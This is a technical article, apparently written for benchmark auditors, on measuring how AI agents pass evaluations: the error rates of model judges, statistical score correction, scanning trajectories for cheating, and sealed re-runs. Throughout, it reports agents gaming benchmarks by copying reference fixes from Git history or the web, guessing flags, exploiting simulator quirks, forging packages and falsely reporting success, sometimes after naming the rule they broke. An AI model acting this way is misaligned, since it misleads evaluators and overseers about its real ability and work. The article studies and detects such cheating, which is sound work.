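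*OSReward* measures how well current models judge runs without such tools. Its 1,019 runs come from websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and three people labelled each one. It tested 27 models as judges, giving each the last five screenshots of a run and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. A subset of 284 runs, OSReward-Hard, consists mostly of cases on which the labellers disagreed.

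| Judge | Runs judged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 106 by Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web | 88% | 60% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | The same 106 | 88% | 40% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | The same 106 | 69% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSReward | 91.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSReward-Hard | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | OSReward | 96.6% | 20.2% |
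| Gemini 3 Flash | OSReward-Hard | 86.0% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single prompt | OSWorld | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| VeriCUA, with Gemini 3 Flash | OSWorld | 71.3% | 13.9% |

Rows are comparable only if they cover the same runs. The OSWorld rows use the benchmark's own scripts as the reference, which make mistakes too.

The best judges accept far fewer failures than those of 2025, but some now reject many successes. The Universal Verifier missed 31% of the successful runs, so a score based on it would usually be too low. VeriCUA abstained on 22% of the OSWorld runs, and the table counts these as failures. Counting them this way is sensible for someone choosing training runs, who mainly wants to keep bad ones out. An auditor estimating a score should have people label the undecided runs instead.

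### What judges get wrong

The most common mistake judges make is accepting unfinished work. In *OSReward*, this accounted for two thirds of all wrong verdicts and was the leading error of every judge. In a typical example from *AgentRewardBench*, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

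Judges also rely heavily on the agent's own account. In another run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened one from the first row. It described this as the correct product, and the judge, which had no screenshots, agreed. Screenshots don't fully solve the problem. *OSReward* gave judges screenshots and a warning that the agent's history might falsely claim success, but removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions still changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing the selection of screenshots altered only 5–7%, similar to the 6–9% that changed when the same judgement was repeated with some randomness.

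Checking the machine is a better remedy than removing the text, which lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. *VeriCUA* did this check and rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent had falsely reported success.

A judge may also overlook a condition that the agent didn't meet. One task in *OSReward* called for a recently popular documentary, but the agent chose one visibly dated 2017 and presented it as recent. Such details are harder to catch in long runs. The paper tested eight judges on OSWorld, and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once a run exceeded 16 steps, since the last five screenshots may not show what happened earlier.

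Judges tend to favour outputs from their own model or its relatives. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on text and programming tasks whose criteria a program could check. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output on a criterion it had failed when the output was their own, so the bias affects objective criteria too. *AgentLens* (2026) had two judges from different model families compare coding agents. Both judges favoured their own family's agent in 18% of the comparisons, whereas both favoured the rival family's agent in only 5%.

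Xue and colleagues argued that this bias matters less for web tasks because the judge sees mostly screenshots of websites, which no language model wrote. This argument is reasonable for WebJudge, which doesn't read the agent's reasoning or final answer, but less convincing for judges that do, because that text strongly affects their verdicts. *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, compared with GPT-5.5's ratings, but the two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

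Adding judges helps only a little, because they tend to misjudge the same runs. A majority vote of the three best judges in *OSReward* was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

### Labelling a sample

An auditor can measure a judge's errors by writing down what counts as success and then labelling some runs by hand. The corrected score depends on the standard the labellers use. For example, Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labelled successful and rejected 8 under their own guidelines.

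The auditor then draws runs at random from those behind the score, including runs that the judge rejected. A sample of only accepted runs gives the judge's precision but neither of its two error rates. At least two people should label each run without seeing the judge's verdict. When Rosset and colleagues showed labellers the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the labellers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed real faults, or some may have deferred to the judge. Careful labelling is slow; the *OSReward* labels took about 800 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per run.

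To correct a score, an auditor needs to count the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures separately, to get its recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*. Overall agreement combines the two kinds of error. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, reports that a judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. The 13 disagreements could raise or lower a score, depending on how many were wrong passes.

### Correcting the score

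If an agent's true success rate is *θ*, the judge accepts a share *R* of its successes and a share *F* of its failures. The score *p* that the judge produces is therefore

*p* = *Rθ* + *F*(1 − *θ*),

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval.

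Suppose a judge accepted 340 of an agent's 1,000 runs, for a score of 34%. The auditor labels 100 runs and finds 20 successes and 80 failures. The judge accepted 18 of those successes and 16 of those failures, so *R* is 90% and *F* is 20%. The corrected score is (34 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 20%.

The corrected score of 20% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 points either side. If the judge had accepted 20 of the 80 failures instead of 16, which could easily happen by chance, *F* would be 25% and the corrected score about 14%. The hand labels alone also give 20%, with a narrower interval of about 8 points either side.

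With so few labels from the same agent, it is better to estimate the share of successes separately for the runs the judge accepted and those it rejected. In the sample, 18 of the 34 accepted runs and 2 of the 66 rejected runs had succeeded. Applying these shares to all 340 accepted and 660 rejected runs gives 180 + 20 = 200 successes, again 20%, with an interval of about 6.5 points either side. The standard formula is more useful when the auditor has a much larger labelled set or wants to apply previously measured error rates to new runs.

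### When the correction fails

The formula divides by *R* − *F*, so it magnifies every error when a judge barely distinguishes success from failure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then widen sharply. For Claude Opus 4.8, *R* − *F* is 80 points on all of *OSReward*, so a one-point error in *p* becomes a 1.25-point error in the corrected score. On the hard runs, *R* − *F* is 39.5 points, and the same error becomes 2.5 points.

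Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 97.7% of the successes and 97.5% of the failures in OSReward-Hard. With these rates, the formula would correct a score of 97.5% to 0%, 97.6% to 50%, and 97.7% to 100%. One run out of 284 changes the score by about 0.35 percentage points, which is more than this entire 0.2-point range, so this judge's verdicts are useless for estimating a success rate on such runs. A corrected score below 0% or above 100% means that the sample was too small or that the error rates don't fit the runs.

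The judge's error rates must also use the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that detected about a fifth of the known fault patterns in conversations with transaction agents. That detection rate can't correct a rate of faulty turns, because one pattern may cover many turns. In one batch the judge reported no faults, and the paper concludes that only human labels could then show how many faults it contained.

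A judge's measured error rates no longer apply once the judge changes. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, its false-positive rate on 140 runs fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it missed rose from 24% to 44%. Using the old error rates to correct the new judge's scores would have adjusted for false positives that it mostly no longer made.

A judge's error rates can also differ between agents, so rates measured on one agent may not correct another's score. Rosset and colleagues checked Online-Mind2Web's judge against the verdicts of the Universal Verifier. Measured against those verdicts, the benchmark's judge accepted 23% of Fara-7B's failures but 49% of GPT-5's. It gave GPT-5 a score of 62.0%, compared with 48.6% from the Universal Verifier. Correcting the judge's score with the error rates from Fara-7B's runs moves it further away,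 to 65%. With the rates from GPT-5's own runs, the formula gives 48%.

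## Reading the records of passing runs

A language model can also help an auditor find out how an agent passed. The auditor reads the trajectories of runs that the grader has accepted to see which commands the agent ran and what they returned.

A trajectory contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, and the agent's actions and their results, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Some logs also include file operations and network requests, as Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*.

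*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with unusually complete evidence. GPT-5.6 had to add a module to Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. It searched the repository's full history for the module's file name, found the later commit that had added the module, and printed the finished module and its tests from that commit. Its submission matched the module almost line for line, except for details such as quotation marks and the wording of comments. The trajectory shows that the agent looked for the solution, saw it and used it. An auditor couldn't have told from the search alone whether the pass depended on it.

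### Choosing and scanning the runs

People can't read thousands of trajectories, and a small random sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If 3 runs in 1,000 contain a successful cheat, someone who reads 100 random runs has a 74% chance of finding none. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest also reading runs with odd statistics, such as passes with very few steps, or passes on hard tasks by an agent that failed easier ones. This works well for finding cheats but gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because the auditor picked those runs for looking suspicious. Estimating a rate requires reading every pass or a random sample of them.

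A text search can cover every run with little computation. For Cybench, Kouremetis and colleagues searched for web queries that contained a competition's name or the word "writeup", commands that looked for files named "flag", and attempts to read files such as `solution.sh`. Luo and colleagues searched for use of the Git history, contact with outside servers, and access to files that the grader depends on. If an agent had printed something from the history, their scan also compared that output with the submission. In the Ansible run, 78% of the names in the code overlapped between the two.

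Text searches produce false alarms. In a security challenge, the command `cat /flag` may be part of a legitimate attack that the agent sends to the target server, whereas on the agent's own machine it is an attempt to find a leaked flag. Searches also miss cases that use unexpected words. When Dubois and colleagues looked for runs where a model had refused to continue, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models often used different words to refuse. A match is therefore only a reason to examine a run more closely, and a judge should also read the runs with no matches, as Luo and colleagues' judges did when they read every passing run.

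### Judges that check each other

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each run. The models' prompts list the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and include an "other" category for anything new. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 and lists the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat.

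Auditors disagree about whether to tell the judge if a run passed. Cursor hid the outcome from its judge model, which prevents the model from treating a pass as a sign of honest work. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI told its judge models the outcome because they struggled to work it out from the trajectory. CAISI also gave them the intended solution, which made them much more reliable at recognising unintended ones.

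An auditor can combine the two approaches by giving the judge the intended solution, hiding the outcome, and checking afterwards which flagged runs passed. The judge may need the solution to recognise a copied fix, but it doesn't need the outcome to decide whether an agent opened a walkthrough. This works only if the batch includes failed runs, since otherwise the judge could guess that every run had passed.

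Judges have trouble with long trajectories. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and it overlooked signs of cheating in runs of more than 100 messages. Their average run had about 111. They therefore ran the text search after the judge had finished and asked the judge to reconsider anything it had missed.

Luo and colleagues had a second judge argue against the first. If the first judge called a pass legitimate, the second tried to show that the agent had cheated, without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge called the pass unearned, the second saw its reasons and checked whether the evidence supported them. When the two disagreed, a different model made the final decision. Disagreements changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

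A person should then check a sample that includes runs the judges cleared. In Kouremetis and colleagues' audit, a human reviewer checked flagged actions, medium-confidence verdicts and unresolved disagreements. But the researchers generally accepted a clean verdict automatically when the judge and the text search agreed on it, so any cheating that both missed still counts as a clean pass.

CAISI's search found little successful cheating on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Hamin and Edelman report that agents looked up newer code in at least 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in at least 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench. In one of its tasks, GPT-4o had to use a specific weakness to send a website's server into an endless loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

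Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, but none had guessed correctly. An audit that counts attempts will therefore report a much higher rate than one that counts only unearned passes.

### Answers supplied by the scaffold

Reading runs one at a time can miss a pattern visible only across many. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Meerkat, a system they built to find such patterns. Meerkat groups similar runs, then has an agent search the groups and investigate the suspicious ones. It found cheating in at least 28 submissions on nine benchmarks, including the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2. In those three, the developers' scaffolds supplied the answers.

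A scaffold can supply an answer in an instruction file that the model reads before it starts a task. The model may then do nothing suspicious, because it is only following its instructions. An auditor therefore has to compare what the scaffold gave the model before its first action with the reference solution and the hidden tests. General advice, such as a reminder to run the tests before submitting, is a normal part of a scaffold. Instructions supply an answer when they contain something the agent was supposed to work out for that particular task. Comparing runs of different tasks helps the auditor tell the two apart, because general advice recurs across tasks.

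When a model finds a shortcut by itself, other agents on the same benchmark may find it too, and the benchmark's maintainers can close it for everyone. An answer contained in a scaffold inflates only the entries that use that scaffold, and cleaning the official test environment does not remove it. It is also not evidence that the model tends to cheat, since the same model may behave honestly in another scaffold.

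Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* makes a similar distinction in its penalties. The maintainers give a run zero if the model exploited a loophole, for example by finding a solution online, but they remove the whole submission for what they call cheating. They also now require trajectories for all passing runs.

### Why estimates for Cybench differ

Three audits of Cybench have produced very different rates of cheating:

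| | CAISI | Meerkat | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | At least 0.3% of all logs | 3.4% of passes (16 of 464) | 37.1% of passes (78 of 210) |
| Models with at least one such pass | 2 | 4 | 20 of 22 |
| What counted | Using a flag or walkthrough found online to solve the task | Searching for public walkthroughs or overwriting tests to solve the task | Any search for the challenge's solution, or for the flag in the agent's own sandbox, in a run that passed |

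The different denominators explain only part of the gap. CAISI's 0.3% of logs would equal Meerkat's 3.4% of passes only if about 9% of CAISI's runs had passed, and would equal 37.1% only if fewer than 1% had passed.

The two audits also covered largely different models. CAISI searched old logs, mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025, and found successful cheating only by o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest. Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, tested mainly models from 2026. Neither audit found that DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model in both, had passed a challenge by cheating. This is consistent with newer models causing much of the increase, but the evidence is weak because the model passed none of the 23 challenges in Dreadnode's baseline condition. Ability also did not seem to predict cheating among Dreadnode's 22 models.

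CAISI used all 40 Cybench challenges, while Dreadnode used only the 23 of medium difficulty. This may have raised Dreadnode's rate, since an agent has less reason to look up the answer to an easy challenge.

Agents in both audits could reach the internet, but CAISI's agents had to write their own commands to download pages. Dreadnode made access easier by giving its agents tools for searching the web and reading pages. In Dreadnode's audit, 161 of the 167 baseline runs with a cheating attempt involved the web. Running CAISI's older models with Dreadnode's tools would help separate the effect of the tools from that of the models.

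Dreadnode's definition was also broader. It included passes in which the agent searched for the solution but didn't need what it found, whereas Meerkat counted only runs in which the shortcut solved the task. So some of Dreadnode's 78 passes are probably not retrieved passes.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already forbid cheating, which would lower their cheating rates. That can't explain CAISI's figure, because CAISI says its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

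However, instructions make a large difference. Dreadnode ran each model on each challenge under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs. It discarded 23 of them because Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without attempting the challenges.

| Instruction | Passes that involved cheating | Average pass rate without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
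| A list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The cheating rate varied sixfold with the instructions, although the challenges were the same and the models nearly the same. A cheating rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the instructions. The strictest instructions mainly reduced web searches, which fell from 161 runs to 25. Runs in which agents searched their own sandbox for the answer rose slightly, from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

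The results for individual models are less certain because Dreadnode ran each combination only once. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four challenges by chance.

### Violations on SWE-Bench Pro

Luo and colleagues work at Scale AI, the company that built SWE-Bench Pro. They audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks and divided the unearned passes into violations and the rest. To call a pass a violation, their judges needed evidence of three things in the trajectory:

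- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do so, unless the act was deceptive in itself.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the act affected the grading or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

In one Terminal-Bench violation, the agent had to write a program that fights other programs in a simulated computer memory. The agent read the simulator's code and found that the supposedly random starting positions depended on the numbers in the competing programs. It added a meaningless number to its own program, tried many values and kept the one that worked best.

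In one run on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the agent opened a web page that showed only an introduction, then claimed that the article had confirmed details that were not on the page. The judges called the pass unearned, but the run did not meet the standard because they had no evidence that the false claims had caused the agent to pass.

The largest changes between models were on SWE-Bench Pro:

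| Model | Matched tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | 95% interval | Tasks with any unearned pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% | 15–38% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% | 60–84% | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% | 4–25% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9% | 1–7% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% | 59–76% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 0–4% | 4.2% |

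The Anthropic and OpenAI models ran on different sets of tasks and in different scaffolds, so the table contains two separate trends. In both, the rate rose steeply and then fell with the newest model. The audit found far fewer violations on the other four benchmarks, where no model's rate exceeded 13%.

GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on only two tasks, but the judges found unearned passes on another 29 without enough evidence of a violation. Counting only violations would make its score look almost sound. The fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra holds whether we count only violations or all unearned passes, so it can't be explained by the newer model hiding its intentions better.

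How the tasks were matched also affects the rates. For each developer, Luo and colleagues used the tasks that every model except the newest had passed, and calculated the newest model's rate on only the tasks in that set that it passed too. If the newest model stops copying the fix for a task and fails it, that task is left out of its rate. Fable 5.1 did not pass 13 of the matched tasks that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's rate was 66.7%, so the missing tasks account for only about 7 points of the 62-point fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

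Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36. Only 13 of Fable 5's passes involved no violations, compared with 32 of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5 might have solved some of the other 39 tasks without violations, but its higher score is not evidence that it was better at programming.

The audit doesn't establish why the rates changed. Most of the fall came from agents using reference solutions in the Git history less often, but Luo and colleagues did not ensure that every model had the same access to the history or the internet. The newer models may have been less likely to look for solutions, or fewer may have been available to them. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the other models had one. A violation in any passing attempt counted against the task, so the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than the table shows.

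The rates also do not apply to SWE-Bench Pro as a whole. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 of their tasks, which would be an extraordinary score on the full benchmark, so these tasks are probably not typical.

Two of the researchers checked the judges by labelling 39 runs themselves. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 cases, or 87.2%. That sounds high, but two people who give almost every run the same label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

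*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here *κ* was only 0.25, which means that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. When the researchers also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs, with a *κ* of 0.54. The judges gave the same label as the researchers on all 31.

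Whenever the two researchers disagreed, the same one was harsher, so the published figures fit only one result, in which both agreed that 33 of the 39 passes were unearned and only one was legitimate. The judges had found unearned passes on only about 9% of all the tasks that models passed, so the sample must have come mainly from runs they had flagged. The check supports the judges' flags, at least in the clearer cases, but it barely tests whether they missed other unearned passes.

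### What a trajectory leaves out

An agent that memorised a fix during training can open the right file, make the correct change and run the tests, and the trajectory will look like the work of a skilled programmer. A judge may suspect memorisation if the agent makes an unusual choice that matches the reference fix exactly, but the agent could have reached it independently. A clean trajectory is therefore evidence that the agent didn't retrieve the fix during the run, but little evidence that it didn't memorise the fix in training.

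Readers can't tell from a trajectory in which an agent copies an answer whether the agent could have solved the task without it. When Kouremetis and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to solve the 23 Cybench challenges legitimately, it failed only three and showed no sign of cheating on the rest. Without that instruction, it had passed 11 of the challenges by cheating, so it must have solved at least 8 of those by itself when told to.

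## Re-running agents with the shortcuts blocked

To measure how much a leak raised a score, an auditor needs a *sealed re-run*, which repeats the evaluation with the known leaks closed. Counting tainted passes, in which the agent retrieved the fix, is not enough because the agent could have solved some of those tasks anyway.

Suppose an agent retrieves the fix and passes on a share *a* of all tasks, and would still solve a share *s* of those tasks without the leak. If nothing else changes, sealing lowers the score by

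*a* × (1 − *s*).

The trajectories can show *a*, but only a re-run can show *s*.

### Cursor's study of SWE-Bench Pro

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit at Cursor, in which an auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

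In 57% of all trajectories, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from a later commit in the repository. Both figures include failed trajectories, so they don't have to add up to 63%.

Cursor then closed both routes. Its stricter harness replaced the repository's history with a single new commit before each run and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

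Opus passed about 637 of the 731 tasks (87.1%) with the leaks open, and about 401 of those passes (63%) were tainted. With the leaks closed, it passed about 534 (73%), a net loss of only 103. Discarding every tainted pass instead would have cut the score to 32%, less than half of what Opus achieved with the leaks closed.

If the results on all the other tasks stayed the same, Opus still solved 298 of the 401 tainted tasks, or 74%. The proportion was about the same for IQuest-Coder-V1, which had copied roughly 100 fixes and lost 26 tasks. Jain doesn't report changes task by task, so Opus's true share could be different, but it must be at least about half. Even if Opus had kept all 236 of its untainted passes and solved all 94 tasks it had failed before, the other 204 sealed passes would have to come from tainted tasks. Sealing does not block solutions memorized from training data, so some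 of the passes on tainted tasks may have come from those.

The leaks added 14.1 points in Cursor's set-up, but that figure can't be subtracted from scores from other set-ups. According to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8, which is lower than both of Cursor's scores.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes Composer as a much cheaper alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Cursor gains if buyers distrust its rivals' scores. But Cursor is unlikely to have designed the test to flatter its own model. Composer had the largest gap in the study, sealing widened Opus 4.8's lead over it from 12.4 points to 19.0, and Jain writes that Cursor does not treat Composer's standard score as reliable. The study does help Cursor in another way,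 because Jain uses it to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench.

### Scale AI's 351 tasks

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI re-ran an unnamed frontier model, with GitHub blocked, on the 351 tasks it had passed after copying the reference solution from GitHub. They report that it still passed 237 of them (68%) and failed the other 114.

Some of those 114 losses may be due to chance. An agent passes some tasks by luck, and if an auditor repeats only the tasks that passed, luck can only lower the count. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that Opus 4.8 passed 68.5% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks on a single attempt and 73.0% on at least one of two attempts. It therefore passed about 64% on both, so about 7% of its passes would fail in an identical repeat. At that rate, chance would explain roughly 23 of Scale AI's 114 losses. The real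 number may be smaller, because an agent that can look up the fix again will probably pass again.

Repeating every task avoids this bias, since lucky passes in one condition balance lucky passes in the other. Dan and colleagues mention such a comparison from a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes, for a net loss of 171 passes.

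### When the loss exceeds the tainted passes

A score can also fall by more than the number of tainted passes an auditor found, as happened when *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compared leaking and cleaned SWE-Bench Pro containers. The researchers switched off internet access for both and counted a pass as tainted if the agent had printed the exact commit containing the fix.

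| Model | Score with later history | Score without it | Points lost | Tainted passes, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than its tainted passes would suggest, probably because it could solve some of those tasks unaided. Opus 4.6 lost more than its tainted passes would suggest. The count of tainted passes misses agents that read the fix in other ways, such as listing a file's changes or opening a later commit that contained the same edit.

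The result for Opus 4.6 also conflicts with Cursor's. Cursor blocked both the history and the web and found a gap of less than one point, whereas blocking the history alone lowered the same model's score by 6.9 points here. The two teams used different scaffolds and instructions, which may have made Opus 4.6 more or less likely to look at the history, and chance may have contributed too. Either way, a gap measured in one scaffold does not reliably predict the gap in another.

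### What to block

An auditor can block a list of known sources, or block everything and allow exceptions. The Center for AI Safety used a list for its SWE-Bench Pro runs, blocking five GitHub addresses, and warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive. Such a list would probably miss a case from Cursor's audit, in which an agent found a copy of SWE-bench on a web page, with the hidden tests and the reference fix. The Center for AI Safety's set-up also keeps the original history in a hidden folder inside the container, where an agent that searched the whole disk might find it.

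Blocking everything by default is safer, but the exceptions can still leak. Cursor allowed package registries, so agents could have retrieved the solutions for some of the 534 passes in the sealed runs, and the true effect of the leaks could be larger than 14.1 points. Dan and colleagues allowed no registries, and some agents forged the packages they couldn't download. The forgeries passed in the agent's own container and failed only when the harness graded the patch in a clean one.

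Cursor removed the entire commit history, including old commits that a developer could legitimately have read. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing only the history after the original issue and blocking the network completely. Removing only the later history is better for measuring a leak because it takes away less of what the agent was entitled to use.

Agents can also copy from each other's runs. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation tasks, reports that in an earlier version, 6% of runs copied from other agents' trajectories on the same machine and another 31% retrieved the original pull request. Each run now gets a fresh container without internet access.

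The auditor should then check that the block worked. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the researchers had switched off web search in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but a second tool still offered it. They found attempts to use that tool in the logs of 15 of 8,424 runs. They couldn't afford to repeat the five affected batches, so they left them out of their results.

### What sealing takes away

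Blocking the web removes legitimate help along with leaked answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers medical questions by searching the web. Its accuracy on the MedXpertQA benchmark fell from 40.6% to 28.5% when they turned search off. Their detector found that the agent had come across the answer on only 23 of 2,450 questions, which could account for less than one of the 12 percentage points lost. Most of the rest probably came from losing ordinary research, so attributing the whole drop to leaked answers would greatly overstate their effect.

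Tasks with no published answer are a useful control because the web can only help with them legitimately. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max 82 unsolved problems from the theoretical sciences, with and without web access. A judge model credited it with five solutions in each condition, but with substantial partial progress on 68 problems with the web and 59 without it. An auditor could run such a control in the same scaffold to estimate how much of the drop in score after blocking the web comes from losing legitimate help rather than copied answers.

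Restrictions can also make legitimate work harder. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under security rules like those of a large company. The strictest rules combined a short list of permitted websites with a mostly read-only disk and no administrator rights. The agents lost between 7.1 and 18.3 points, although the rules were not meant to close a leak. When the 89 reference solutions were rerun under these rules, 50 still worked, 32 needed rewriting, and seven tasks had become impossible. Those figures reflect the whole set of rules, not just the network limits, but rerunning the reference solutions would also show whether a sealed environment has broken any tasks.

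### Chance and instructions

Two runs of the same agent rarely give the same score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as is typical in their results, two runs can easily differ by up to 4 points by chance. Cursor's gaps of 14.1 and 20.7 points are far too large to be chance. But if its results for Opus 4.6 came from single runs, a gap of less than one point would be compatible with a leak that raised the score by several points.

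*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs, and a 1-point difference about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, so measuring small leaks precisely takes many runs.

Consistent results across models can partly make up for few runs. *Claw-SWE-Bench* ran eight models once before and once after removing later commits from SWE-bench Multilingual. The largest loss was 8.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0 points, which by itself could be chance, but none of the eight models scored higher after the clean-up. If the clean-up had no effect, that would be about as unlikely as eight coin tosses all coming up heads.

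Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than total scores do. *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran Qwen-3.8-Max three times on 72 game-programming tasks with the same set-up. The model solved 45 tasks at least once but only 20 every time, so the result changed on 25 tasks. If an agent passes a task in one open run and fails it in one sealed run, that is therefore weak evidence that the pass depended on the leak.

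Instructions affect the results here too, as they did on Cybench. Jain notes that the model tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that the leak made almost no difference to Qwen3.5 27B until the model was told to inspect the history. That instruction raised its score in the leaking containers from 47.4% to 55.5%. An auditor would need a sealed run with the same instruction to attribute the rise to the leak, since reading older history might also help.

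The environment can also prompt a search. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the bug no longer occurred in the newer version installed in the container. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

### A short protocol

1. Use the same model version, reasoning setting, scaffold, instructions, time limit and tasks in both conditions. Change only the access that leaks answers, and grade every patch in a clean container.
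2. Before the sealed runs, confirm that the reference fix still passes and that the agent can't reach the known sources. Afterwards, search the logs for any source that was missed.
3. Run every task several times in each condition. A few runs are enough for a gap as large as Cursor's, while a gap of 2 points needs about nine.
4. Report how many tasks did better with the leak open and how many did better with it closed, along with the net difference and its uncertainty. Dan and colleagues report scaffold comparisons in this way. The model Kimi K3, for example, solved 6 tasks only in the scaffold Pi and 17 only in OpenCode, a difference of 1.7 points with an interval of 0.3 to 3.2.
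5. Compare these changes with the trajectories. Losses on tasks where the agent had retrieved the fix measure its dependence on the leak. If it also does much worse on tasks where it had retrieved nothing, the audit may have missed a leak, or the seal may have removed something the agent legitimately needed.

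## Telling retrieved answers from memorised ones

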